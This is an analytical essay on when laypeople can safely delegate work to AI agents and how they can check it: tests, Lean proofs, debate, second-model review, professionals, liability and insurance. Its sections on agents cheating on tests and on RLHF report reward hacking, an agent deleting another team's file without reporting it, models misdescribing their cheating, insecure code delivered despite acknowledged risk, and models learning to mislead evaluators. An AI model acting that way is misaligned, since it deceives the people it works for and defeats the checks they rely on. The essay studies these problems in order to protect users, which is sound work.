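*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* gives a rule that leaves out checking. A user who knows the AI's error on a particular kind of task should delegate if that error is below what they can tolerate. If the error is uncertain and one bad failure could outweigh many small gains, a more cautious user compares their tolerance with a pessimistic estimate of the error. Suppose the owner will accept a 5% chance of a faulty site. Twenty sound sites in a row are not enough evidence, because an agent that fails 10% of the time would produce such a run about one time in eight. She would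 need 59 in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. Somebody still has to inspect all those sites properly, but one careful study could serve every customer.

In *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) also leave out the cost of checking. They interviewed executives at nine companies and sorted decisions by how clearly the data determine the answer and how damaging a mistake would be. They would automate clear, low-risk decisions and keep unclear, high-risk ones under human leadership.

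| Proposal | User's expertise | Cost of checking | Stakes | AI's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiulkanov's flowchart | Required | No | Only whether truth matters | No |
| Anthropic | Required | No | No | Yes |
| Clifford | Part of both costs | Yes | No | No |
| *Delegation* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One Useful Thing | Improves every term | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Someone else can supply it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
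| Sebastian and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

The biologists' guide considers all four factors, but it has users do uncheckable tasks themselves. Contract-first decomposition fits laypeople better because it lets another person or system supply the missing expertise. I would apply it, but make the floor depend mainly on the possible loss and let a person with no better option delegate an uncheckable part when a failure would leave nobody much worse off.

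### Users, agents or the law

A user who applies the rule herself knows what losses she could bear and what alternatives she has. The tenant, for example, knows better than any software company whether she can get help from a cousin who is a lawyer. But she may overestimate her ability to check, and she may never learn which parts need checking. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a tiny difference in verification ability can switch someone from never delegating to always delegating, so a small misjudgement could have a large effect.

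An agent is better placed than a site's owner to recognise that a site which stores addresses needs a database rule. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent decline work when it can't supply the required evidence, but the owner would not know what evidence to require. The company that supplies the agent could set a standard list of required evidence for each kind of task.

Declining outright would leave the tenant with nothing. A warning lets her decide, but it is easy to ignore. In tests by Deng and colleagues, agents sometimes acknowledged a security risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. Tomašev and colleagues write that overseers who get too many approval requests start approving them by habit, and propose that agents interrupt people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Referring the user to someone else seems the most useful response. For example, an agent could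 build the booking site but keep it private, and write a short message asking a programmer to try to read the customer records without logging in.

Competition discourages such restraint, because an agent that skips checks can be faster and cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for mandatory checks on certain tasks, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data. Mandatory checks are most justified when the harm falls on people other than the owner, such as the owner's customers.

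A legal rule cannot easily distinguish a tenant who can't afford a lawyer from one who can. It may also price people out. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become "a luxury good", and want a minimum level of reliability for all users. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting existing arrangements at the expense of progress. Requiring litigants to check their drafts is less drastic than a ban, but it still leaves the checking to the people least able to do it. A law that made website builders protect their databases by default, as Wiz recommends, would make the supplier responsible instead.

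### Evidence that rules change what people delegate

There is very little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 that any of these rules changes what people delegate. Universities have copied Tiulkanov's chart for years, but that doesn't show that their students delegate differently. Awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough, since some of the non-developers surveyed by Fawzy and colleagues never checked their code, and the warning about the bank's chatbot in the fund experiment had no detectable effect. However, neither study tested a rule about delegation.

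One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms firm in the study by Sebastian and colleagues, provides the clearest example of a rule in use. The company decided that it must never give a customer a wrong price, and it uses this limit to determine which customer interactions its agents can handle alone and which need a human. It also tries new agents on small groups of customers first. This is the company's own account, with no comparison group. One NZ also has specialists who can check prices, and a named person responsible for each agent.

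People may already decide what to delegate roughly by how easily they can check the result. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They give no figures, and those were also among the first things the technology could do well. Lovable reported 100,000 applications a day in early 2026, which suggests that many people stop limiting themselves to work they can easily check once an agent makes a long task almost free, although some of those applications are hobby projects that need no check.

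## Tests, proofs and other AI systems as checks for laypeople

Contract-first decomposition lets laypeople delegate work they cannot judge, as long as something else can check it. Tests, formal proofs and second AI systems require the least human effort because a machine does most of the checking, but the user still has to judge the check itself. A shop owner who delegates a program does not have to read the code, but she has to know whether the tests cover what matters to her, whether the proved statement matches what she meant, or why she should believe the second system over the first.

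### What tests catch

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. To test that the booking site never gives two customers the same time, a programmer might book Anna for half an hour at 10:00, try to book Ben at 10:15, and check that the site refuses. A computer can run hundreds of such tests in seconds and repeat them after every change, so tests are good at catching repairs that break something else. But they miss errors in cases nobody thought to try. If the only test tries to book Ben at 10:00, a site that accepts him at 10:15 will still pass.

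The owner will usually have the agent write the tests as well, so one misunderstanding can end up in both the site and its tests. Suppose she asks for "24-hour free cancellation", meaning that customers have 24 hours after booking to change their minds. The agent instead builds a site that lets them cancel for free until 24 hours before the appointment. It then writes a test in which a customer books on Monday for Friday, cancels on Wednesday and pays nothing. The site passes because the test contains the same mistake.

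She could catch this herself if the agent listed its tests in plain language, since she knows that the Wednesday customer should have paid. But a list won't show her which tests are missing. The agent that wrote 33 checks for its file-import feature still left it open to attack, and showing her all 33 would not have helped her.

### Agents that cheat on tests

An agent told to make a failing test pass can fix the program, but it can also edit the test or add code that returns the expected answer for the made-up customer used in the test. In all three cases, the owner sees a message that all tests have passed. Researchers call the last two reward hacking.

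How often agents cheat varies widely by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's newer Gemini 4 models. Small gaps between models mean little, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be noise, so a user who can choose the model has reason to consider it. Someone who buys a site through a website builder, however, may not know which model wrote it.

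These figures cover more than faked test results, because Gray Swan also counts agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or that cross a boundary they should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or doing something the rules forbid. All five models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when the institute asked them about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute used another AI system to look for cheating. That system misses some cases, so the institute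 treats its counts as lower bounds.

NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solve an evaluation task by finding information they were not supposed to have. This affects a shopkeeper indirectly, by inflating the benchmark scores she might use to choose an agent, although she would hardly mind if an agent working for her found a good solution online and used it.

There is no good figure for how often agents tamper with tests in ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, 45 of which a language model labelled as test tampering. The complaints are unverified, and people can only report what they notice, so the collection leaves out most users who never open the test files.

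The obvious remedy is to keep some tests where the agent can't see or change them. The owner can't arrange that, but the platform that builds her site could. It could log in as one invented customer, request another's bookings, and refuse to publish the site if the request succeeds. A fixed set of such tests would work for thousands of shops and catch the common faults. The owner would only have to ask which faults the tests cover.

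### What a proof checker adds

Tests cover one case at a time, whereas a formal proof can cover every case at once. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, an author writes out every step of an argument in a programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether any human has understood it.

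Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a newly announced Lean proof, made with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Very few people could follow such a proof line by line, but anyone with a computer can run Lean's checker on it and have Lean list the axioms it depends on, in case the author slipped in an extra assumption.

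Users still have to read the statement being proved. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean's main library of mathematics. Roughly, if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is not one of the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A mathematics student can compare this with a textbook in a few minutes, but the comparison also depends on the library defining the function correctly.

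A formal statement that contains a mistake can be easy to prove. Suppose it accidentally required s to be both larger and smaller than zero. No number meets that condition, so the statement would have no counterexamples, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. The proof would be valid but would show nothing about the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians are fairly safe from this mistake because they have agreed on what the hypothesis says for more than 150 years, whereas nobody has written down what the shop's booking site is supposed to do.

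### Turning a wish into a specification

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. The owner might say that only she and the customer should be able to see a booking. An agent could turn this into a rule such as "whenever the site sends someone the details of a booking, that person is the owner or the customer who made it". She can read the rule and confirm that it says what she meant. A proof that the program satisfies the rule would cover every request a stranger could send.

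Even so, a site that never shows any booking to anyone satisfies the rule, so she needs a second rule that customers who log in can see their own bookings. "No booking is charged twice" has the same weakness, since a site that never charges anybody satisfies it.

The proof also depends on assumptions. For example, it may assume that the company hosting the database has switched on the database's access rules. If the rules are off, anyone can access the addresses, even though the proof is still valid. The owner can't check these assumptions against the real system, so someone else has to.

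VERINA, a benchmark published in 2025, tests whether models can write a program, a formal specification and a proof that the two match. The best model at the time wrote a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose for only about half of the tasks, and it almost never completed a proof. Models have since become far better at proofs, but that progress doesn't fully carry over to specifications, because a machine can check a proof without human help, while only the user can say whether a specification describes what she wanted.

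Amazon's programming tool Kiro, also released in 2025, turns a request into a list of requirements of the form "when this happens, the system shall do that", which the user can correct before the agent writes any code. A layperson could read these requirements because they are ordinary sentences, although Amazon designed the tool for programmers. In an approach that Fakhoury and colleagues tested with 15 programmers in 2024, the model proposes example inputs and outputs, and the user says whether each is right. The programmers judged AI-written code more accurately with this help.

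Examples seem the more promising form for laypeople, because they raise questions that are easy to miss in a general rule. The agent could ask the owner whether Anna should see her own booking (yes), whether Anna should see Ben's (no), and whether the assistant who works on Saturdays should see both. The last question would show the owner that the rule she had just confirmed locks her assistant out. The card companies' rules would still be missing from the list if neither she nor the agent brought them up. There is little evidence on how often laypeople confirm a wrong specification or whether they notice a missing one.

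### Critique and debate

Scalable oversight methods help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Researchers devised them mainly to let developers train AI systems more capable than themselves, but the shop owner is in much the same position when she relies on an agent.

In critique, a second system looks for faults in the first one's work and explains them to whoever is judging it. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. For a layperson, a critique is most useful when it comes with a demonstration, such as a customer's address that the second system has read without permission. If the second system reports no faults, the layperson can't tell whether it searched thoroughly.

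In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. The hope is that an equally able opponent can expose a false claim more easily than the other system can defend it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest tests of AI debate on non-experts, with 507 judgments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement. Everyone then chose again.

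| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People clearly improved on their own first answers after reading a debate. But 57.6% accuracy is 53 correct answers out of 92, and a group guessing with a 50% chance of being right on each question would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The debate group also started lower than the adviser group, so the two groups differed less in final accuracy (9 points) than in improvement. Combining several people's votes helped more, but having them discuss the question first did not help, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% during the discussion.

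Confidence partly indicated who was right. Of the judgments people made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence after a debate, 75% were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments. Only 28% of judgments were that confident.

Other experiments had better results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on disputed claims about COVID-19. Those who saw a debate were right 70.1% of the time, significantly more often than those with a single adviser. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 60% of the time unaided and 88% after a debate between models that could read the story.

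Carro and colleagues point out that debate has worked best in experiments like the last one, where the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see. When judge and debaters have the same information, debate has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer alone. The owner is like Khan's judges in that the debaters can read the program and she can't. But those judges saw quotations from the story in ordinary English and could tell which side they supported, whereas 20 quoted lines of code would help her much less.

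In both kinds of experiment, the single adviser was wrong half the time by design. Real systems are usually built to give the right answer, so these results make ordinary AI advice look less useful than it is. They are still a fair warning about cases where the adviser is wrong.

She could let another AI system judge the debate for her. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small open model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that decline may be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 still beat the human judges, but mostly because they knew more to begin with.

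Oversight may also become less useful as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight methods. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger. A layperson's ability doesn't rise with the agent's, so the gap between them widens.

### Training that rewards persuasion

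Debate relies on the truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, and some kinds of training might weaken that advantage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the model may learn to sound right even when it is wrong.

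In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged a model's work from before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They had three minutes for each answer about a long story and ten for each program. After the model was trained, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The share of wrong work they approved rose by 18.3 points for programs and 24.1 points for answers about stories.

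When Wen and colleagues had computing and engineering students evaluate programs, the students typically ran two or three simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers had rewarded the model during training for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, out of an average of 34. The trained model wrote programs that passed the students' tests but were still wrong, and that were harder to read. A quick check can therefore lose much of its value if the developer also trains the model on it.

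Later work has weakened the finding considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories short, removing the answer from the text in 86% to 88% of cases. The model that scored the answers received none of the story. Under those conditions, a system can learn little except how to sound plausible. When they gave both models the full stories and used a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three settings, not the programming one, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

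Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they had deliberately withheld the story from the scoring model because real people with limited time do not check long sources either. This is a reasonable defence of withholding it from the scoring model, but it does not explain why the model answering the questions should lack it too. The published effect sizes are poor evidence about well-run training, but they may still describe what happens if a company trains on ratings from customers who, like the shop owner, cannot check the work.

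Nobody in this dispute denies the general risk, and Fluri and colleagues say that training on user feedback has already misled people in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research showing that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

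A good record can lead laypeople to trust an AI system too much. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers became more persuasive after being helpful, but human advisers did not. The benefit of arguing for the truth was also clearer for human advisers. If an agent has got the opening hours, photographs and prices right, that record can make its claims about the database more convincing than they should be.

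### When two systems share a blind spot

The owner can avoid being persuaded by having a second system simply accept or reject the work. What this is worth depends on how far the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong. The share of jobs that are wrong and still accepted is

error rate × (1 − share of errors the checker catches)

If an agent gets 10% of its work wrong, an independent checker that catches 80% of the errors leaves 2% of the work wrong but accepted. A checker that shares the agent's blind spots and catches only 30% leaves 7%. A second independent checker that also catches 80% would reduce the 2% to 0.4%, but another checker with the same blind spots would leave the 7% unchanged.

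False alarms make a poor checker even less useful. If each checker also rejects a tenth of the sound work, it wrongly rejects nine jobs out of 100. The independent checker then rejects 17 jobs, eight of them faulty. The other rejects 12, only three of them faulty, and an owner who pays a programmer to look at each one will soon start ignoring the rejections.

Measurements suggest that AI systems' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different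 companies. A model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Agreement can be higher still in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a layperson could not have known which one.

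*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. Some of this correlation must come from events nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, it would be unwise to treat agreement among three models as three independent confirmations.

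*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer than these figures to measuring what share of an agent's errors a second system would catch. The study used 150 errors planted in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4, from another company, raised this to 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study is small and Song could not fully verify the records for the same-model reviews.

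The practical advice is to have a strong model from a different company review the work without seeing the conversation that produced it. In an earlier study by Song, asking the same model to review the work again mostly added false alarms. But even the better pair missed 43% of the planted errors, so if both reviewers find no problems with the owner's site, she still has only weak evidence that nobody can read her customers' addresses.

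## Professionals, liability and insurance in place of the user's check

The shop owner whose AI reviewers found nothing wrong with her booking site could also pay a professional to check it, or arrange for someone else to cover the losses if it fails. She would then have to judge the professional, the contract or the insurance policy instead of the site.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert offers, whether other experts agree with them, how qualified people appraise each expert (including through credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these apply to AI agents better than others do.

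A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from a debate in which one side rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, because coaching produces them too. An agent replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so the owner can learn almost nothing from its manner.

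A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose the owner thinks her site is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An AI reviewer approves 90% of safe sites and 30% of unsafe ones, so its approval raises the probability that hers is safe from 50% to 75%. Approval from a second, independent reviewer with the same record would raise it to 90%. But if the second reviewer always repeats the first, the probability stays at 75%. Goldman proves that the second opinion also adds nothing if that reviewer sometimes disagrees, as long as it is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right. The errors of real AI systems overlap heavily, so a second system's approval probably adds something, but less than an independent reviewer's would. If the second reviewer approves 95% of the safe sites that the first approved and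 80% of the unsafe ones, its approval raises the probability only from 75% to 78%.

A credential is weaker evidence of reliable work from an AI agent than from a person. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually also learned to ask about missing facts and watch for deadlines, but a model that does well on the exam may still overlook a deadline in a real case. Lawyers also have a reason to be careful because they can lose their licences.

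Goldman notes that a novice can often find out about an expert's interests fairly easily, and those interests can matter a great deal. He cites research finding that 38% of cancer drug studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An agent earns no fee, but its supplier does, and users rarely see the instructions the supplier gave it. People who know about an interest may still not use that information, as happened in the fund experiment.

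Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone can later check some claims that only an expert could make in advance. Few people can predict an eclipse, but everyone can see on the day whether it happens. A driver can also see that the car runs again after a repair. Track records don't help with hidden defects unless somebody competent has inspected many of the agent's sites, and that inspection would go out of date whenever the supplier changed the model.

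### When sellers have a reason to cheat

Economists have studied what protects buyers who cannot judge quality at all. In the model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, a customer has either a small problem or a big one, and only the seller can tell which. The seller can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or doing the cheap job and charging for the expensive one.

Liability and verifiability both restrain the seller. Liability means the seller has to solve the customer's problem. Verifiability means the customer can see which job the seller did, for example because the mechanic hands over the replaced part, so the seller cannot charge for a different one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that either condition is enough for every customer to get the right treatment, provided that customers are alike and cannot take the diagnosis elsewhere.

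Verifiability works through prices. Suppose the small job costs the seller 2 and the big one 6. If the seller charges 3 and 7, the profit is 1 either way, so the seller has no reason to lie about which job the customer needs. At 3 and 9, the big job brings in three times the profit, and the seller will always recommend it. Customers who understand this will go to sellers with equal profits on both jobs. In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) found that liability had a crucial effect on how efficiently the market worked, but verifiability had only a minor one. This may be because liability doesn't require customers to work out the seller's profits.

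In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the same kind of market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both sellers and buyers. In single rounds without either condition, sellers with no stated goal always planned to do the small job and charge for the big one, and no buyer approached them. Under liability, every buyer took part, although the sellers still overcharged. Over 16 rounds without liability, falling prices led nearly all the buyers to take part, but most sellers kept doing too little.

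Letting buyers recognise individual sellers did not reliably help. When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise their own profit, a group of four buyers earned $55 in total if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they couldn't. The group would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When the sellers had no stated goal, recognition helped the buyers.

The liability rule removed the option of doing too little, so the experiment doesn't show that the threat of a lawsuit makes AI systems honest. The sellers' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions, and cheating mostly disappeared when Erlei and Meub told them to maximise the total payoff of seller and buyer.

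People seem to understand what liability does for them. In an earlier experiment, Erlei (2025, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*) had people choose whether to buy from sellers run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he had told to maximise the seller's profit. Without either protection, 44% to 50% of people approached an AI seller, depending on what data the model had received, and 66% approached a human one. Under liability, the share was about 78% for both. When human sellers could choose an AI system's goal and buyers could see it, the sellers who chose to benefit both sides won most of the business. That gain disappeared when the goals were hidden, which suggests that suppliers should disclose the goals they give their agents.

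The two conditions only partly hold for delegated work. Liability works only if someone can show that the job failed. A garage's customer can do so when the car won't start, but the shop owner may not learn that her database is open until a stranger has read it. An agent's log can record every change it made, but she would not notice from the log that a database rule was missing.

Prices don't give AI suppliers the right incentives either. A supplier that charges by usage earns more when the agent does unnecessary work, and one that charges a flat monthly fee earns more when the agent does less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also set aside differences in sellers' ability, but an agent that leaves a database open has usually tried to do the job and failed. Seeing what the agent did won't make it more capable, but liability at least gives its supplier a reason to improve it.

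### What a professional's review costs

The price of a review depends mostly on what the reviewer has to check. American lawyers commonly charge between $200 and $500 an hour. Suppose one charges the warehouse worker $300 an hour to review her AI-drafted complaint. Checking when she was fired, whether she went to the federal agency in time and whether her facts support a claim might take an hour. Reading all 20 cited decisions, at 15 minutes each, would take another five hours and bring the bill to $1,800. A lawyer who handles such cases every week might write a new complaint in those six hours.

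The same is true of software and accounts. A full penetration test, in which a security specialist attacks a site in every way they can think of, usually costs several thousand dollars, which is too much for a small shop. A programmer might need only an hour to test whether the customer records can be read without logging in. An accountant could find the misrecorded loan payments in minutes but would need far longer to go through every transaction.

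A simple calculation shows when a review saves money. Let D be what a professional charges to do the job, v the price of a review, and p the chance that the AI's work is sound. If the reviewer catches every fault and has to start again after finding one, the expected cost is v + (1 − p)D. This is less than D only when

v ÷ D < p

If an agent succeeds 65% of the time, paying a professional to review its work saves money only if the review costs less than 65% of what the professional would charge for the whole job. The limit is higher if the reviewer can repair a fault without starting again, and lower if the review misses some faults. Review is poor value when the professional has to repeat the reasoning to check it, as with the choice of a statistical test, or already has a good template for the job. Professionals who sign the work also take responsibility for all of it, including parts they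 would have written differently, and may charge more for this.

The review is also a credence good, because the owner cannot tell whether the programmer spent an hour on her database or five minutes. A reviewer who also sells repairs has a reason to find faults. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention separating doctors from pharmacies as a remedy for this kind of incentive, and the owner could do something similar by paying a fixed fee for the review and having someone else do any repairs. Professional status doesn't guarantee effort, as the lawyers in Charlotin's database show, so she could also ask to watch the programmer request a customer's address and check that the site blocks the request.

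### Licensed firms behind the AI

Some services include the professional in the price. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the regulator for England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder letter. The client has to approve each step. The regulator said the system would not propose case law, because language models are especially likely to get that wrong. Named solicitors answer for the firm's output, and the firm must carry professional insurance.

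This arrangement suits a layperson. She can look up the firm in the regulator's public register in a minute, and she can check the parts she knows about herself, such as whether the customer owes her £900. The firm can charge so little because debt claims are numerous and similar enough for one set of safeguards to cover them all. It would be harder to offer the tenant the same service, because her case may depend on whether a judge thinks the broken heating was serious enough.

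Catalini expects more businesses of this kind. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes his proposal that machines do most of the work and human experts certify the result. Software companies would then sell "liability-as-a-service", doing the work and bearing the risk that it is wrong. A company that promises to pay for faults needs a cheap way to catch them, and it can spread that cost over all its customers.

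### Who pays when unchecked work fails

Most AI suppliers promise much less. Under OpenAI's consumer terms from December 2024, users were to evaluate the accuracy of its output, using human review where appropriate. The terms also limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. The company's usage policy, as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*, also prohibits legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A tenant who uses ChatGPT because she can't get a lawyer would struggle to meet that condition.

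Businesses that use AI are usually responsible to their own customers for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the shop owner has to compensate her customers for a leak, she could try to recover the money from the supplier, but only up to the limit in the supplier's terms.

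Regulators can act against companies that promise too much. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused DoNotPay of selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company had to pay a penalty of $193,000, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), and the FTC's final order in 2025 barred it from making such claims without evidence. The order covers the company's claims about its product, so it doesn't stop anyone from selling poor legal drafts with modest advertising, and it didn't help customers who had already lost a case.

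New laws may shift more of the cost to suppliers. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

The most important change for laypeople may be the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent. A court can also presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, which is the difficulty a layperson has. But only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for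 certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It would not compensate someone for overpaid tax or a lost lawsuit.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In one closely watched American case, an insurer is suing OpenAI over legal help that ChatGPT gave to someone else. Kalish (2026) sets out the insurer's account in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the settlement barred her from reopening the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. According to the complaint, as reported in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions,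 a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the original case, followed by a new lawsuit.

Nippon sued in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists Nippon's three claims as interference with the settlement contract, abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

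In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI also says that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon replies that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's. In support, it notes that OpenAI itself described agents that broke into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on their goal. The case was still pending in October 2026.

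Kalish observes that an unlicensed human friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. He also notes that Nippon relied on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law against corporations practising law seems a more obvious fit. The claim could therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with whether AI companies should be liable.

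A victory for Nippon would not necessarily help laypeople. OpenAI's terms don't limit what the insurer can recover, because it never agreed to them, but a user with the same complaint would have to overcome them. Nippon has also asked the court to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals. That would protect opponents from baseless filings, but it would leave a tenant facing eviction with no help. A ruling that made OpenAI pay for careless advice would be better for her than a ban.

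### Insurance and warranties

The shop owner may assume that her business insurance covers the agent's mistakes. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns that insurers are adding AI exclusions to general liability and professional error policies, and that most businesses haven't checked. Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report which found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that weren't designed for autonomous systems.

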